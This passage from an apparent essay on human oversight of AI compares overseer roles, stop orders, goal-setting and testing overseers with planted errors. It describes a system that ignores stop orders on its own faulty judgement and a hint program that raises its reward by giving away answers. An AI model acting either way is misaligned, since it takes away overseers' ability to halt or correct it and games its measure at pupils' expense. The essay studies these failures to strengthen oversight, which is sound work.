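These results do not support a single standard of expertise for every overseer. The table compares four jobs an overseer might have.

| Job | What reveals a mistake | Cost before that | Can the system ignore the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an action | The task reward, after a trial | Usually a few poor trials | Yes |
| Choosing an action | Later results, if someone records them | The harm from each wrong choice | No, but it may limit the options |
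| Stopping the system | An accident, if the person stops it too late; often nothing, if the stop was needless | Anything from a short delay to irreversible harm | No |
| Setting the goal | A measure of success separate from the goal | Everything the system does wrong in the meantime | No |

The simulated poor teacher in the Large Action Task only made suggestions, and each bad one wasted just a few of the learner's trials. A hospital could likewise let anyone suggest changes to its appointment software if it tested them safely first. But suggestions that the learner may discard are help rather than oversight, because the person making them cannot prevent anything. Making good suggestions is therefore little evidence that someone could be trusted with the power to stop an AI system.

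When a human chooses the action, a wrong choice takes effect immediately, and the person may never learn from the results that it was wrong. A recruiter who turns down a good applicant doesn't see how well that person would have worked. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study did see the results of their choices, but their choices also distorted the evidence.

How much expertise human oversight needs depends on whether the options have already been reliably checked. A non-expert can reasonably choose between two routes that a reliable system has found to be safe. A person who is there to catch dangers the system may have missed needs relevant knowledge that the system lacks. This need not be professional knowledge. For example, a patient may know that they can't tolerate a treatment that otherwise looks best.

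**Stopping.** If a system is allowed to ignore stop orders, they are not a reliable safeguard, even if it is usually right to ignore them. A stop order matters most when the system has misjudged the situation, and the system would use the same faulty judgement to decide whether to obey. Ignoring most of what poor teachers proposed protected learners, but that method can't safely be used for stop orders.

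Designers can instead make needless stops less harmful. If an accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.1%. An overseer can apply such a cautious rule without judging the risk precisely. A factory can give every worker an emergency button because a halted conveyor belt harms nobody. Several moderately observant people may also do better than one expert. If three people each notice 60% of dangers independently, together they notice about 94%. But they will also raise more false alarms, and all three will miss dangers that untrained people can't recognise.

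Overseers need more expertise when stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a robot halfway through an operation. They have to quickly compare the risks of stopping and continuing, and may have to take over. When the AI can stop safely, the most important skill is noticing trouble, which the RLIF experiments separated from skill at the task. For example, someone who can't land an aircraft may still notice that one is heading for the wrong runway.

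A badly set goal is the hardest mistake to detect from a system's own results, because those results are measured against that goal. If a hint program is rewarded when pupils complete puzzles, giving away the answers raises its score. People discover the error only when they measure something else, such as whether pupils can solve a new puzzle without hints.

The people who set the goal need to know how a measure can go wrong, which in this case means knowing how children learn. Technical expertise in AI can't replace that knowledge. Professional knowledge also doesn't settle whose interests should count, and Mandel and colleagues warn that leaving decisions about harm to a small group of experts may introduce considerable bias. Parents and pupils may not know how to design a reward but still have good reasons to object to one. An appeals process that can change the goal allows those objections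 to have some effect.

### Testing the overseer directly

A job title is an indirect measure of most of these skills. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring them more directly by planting errors in an overseer's normal work and recording how many the person catches and how fast. The same test can include correct decisions that look suspicious, to measure how often the person objects without good reason.

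Testing an overseer with planted errors takes a fair number of cases. Someone who catches 20 out of 20 could still plausibly have a true success rate of only 86%, and it takes 29 in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is above 90%. The test also includes only errors that someone thought of, so it can show that a non-expert is good enough at catching familiar mistakes, or that a specialist is not, but it is much weaker evidence about mistakes nobody has foreseen.
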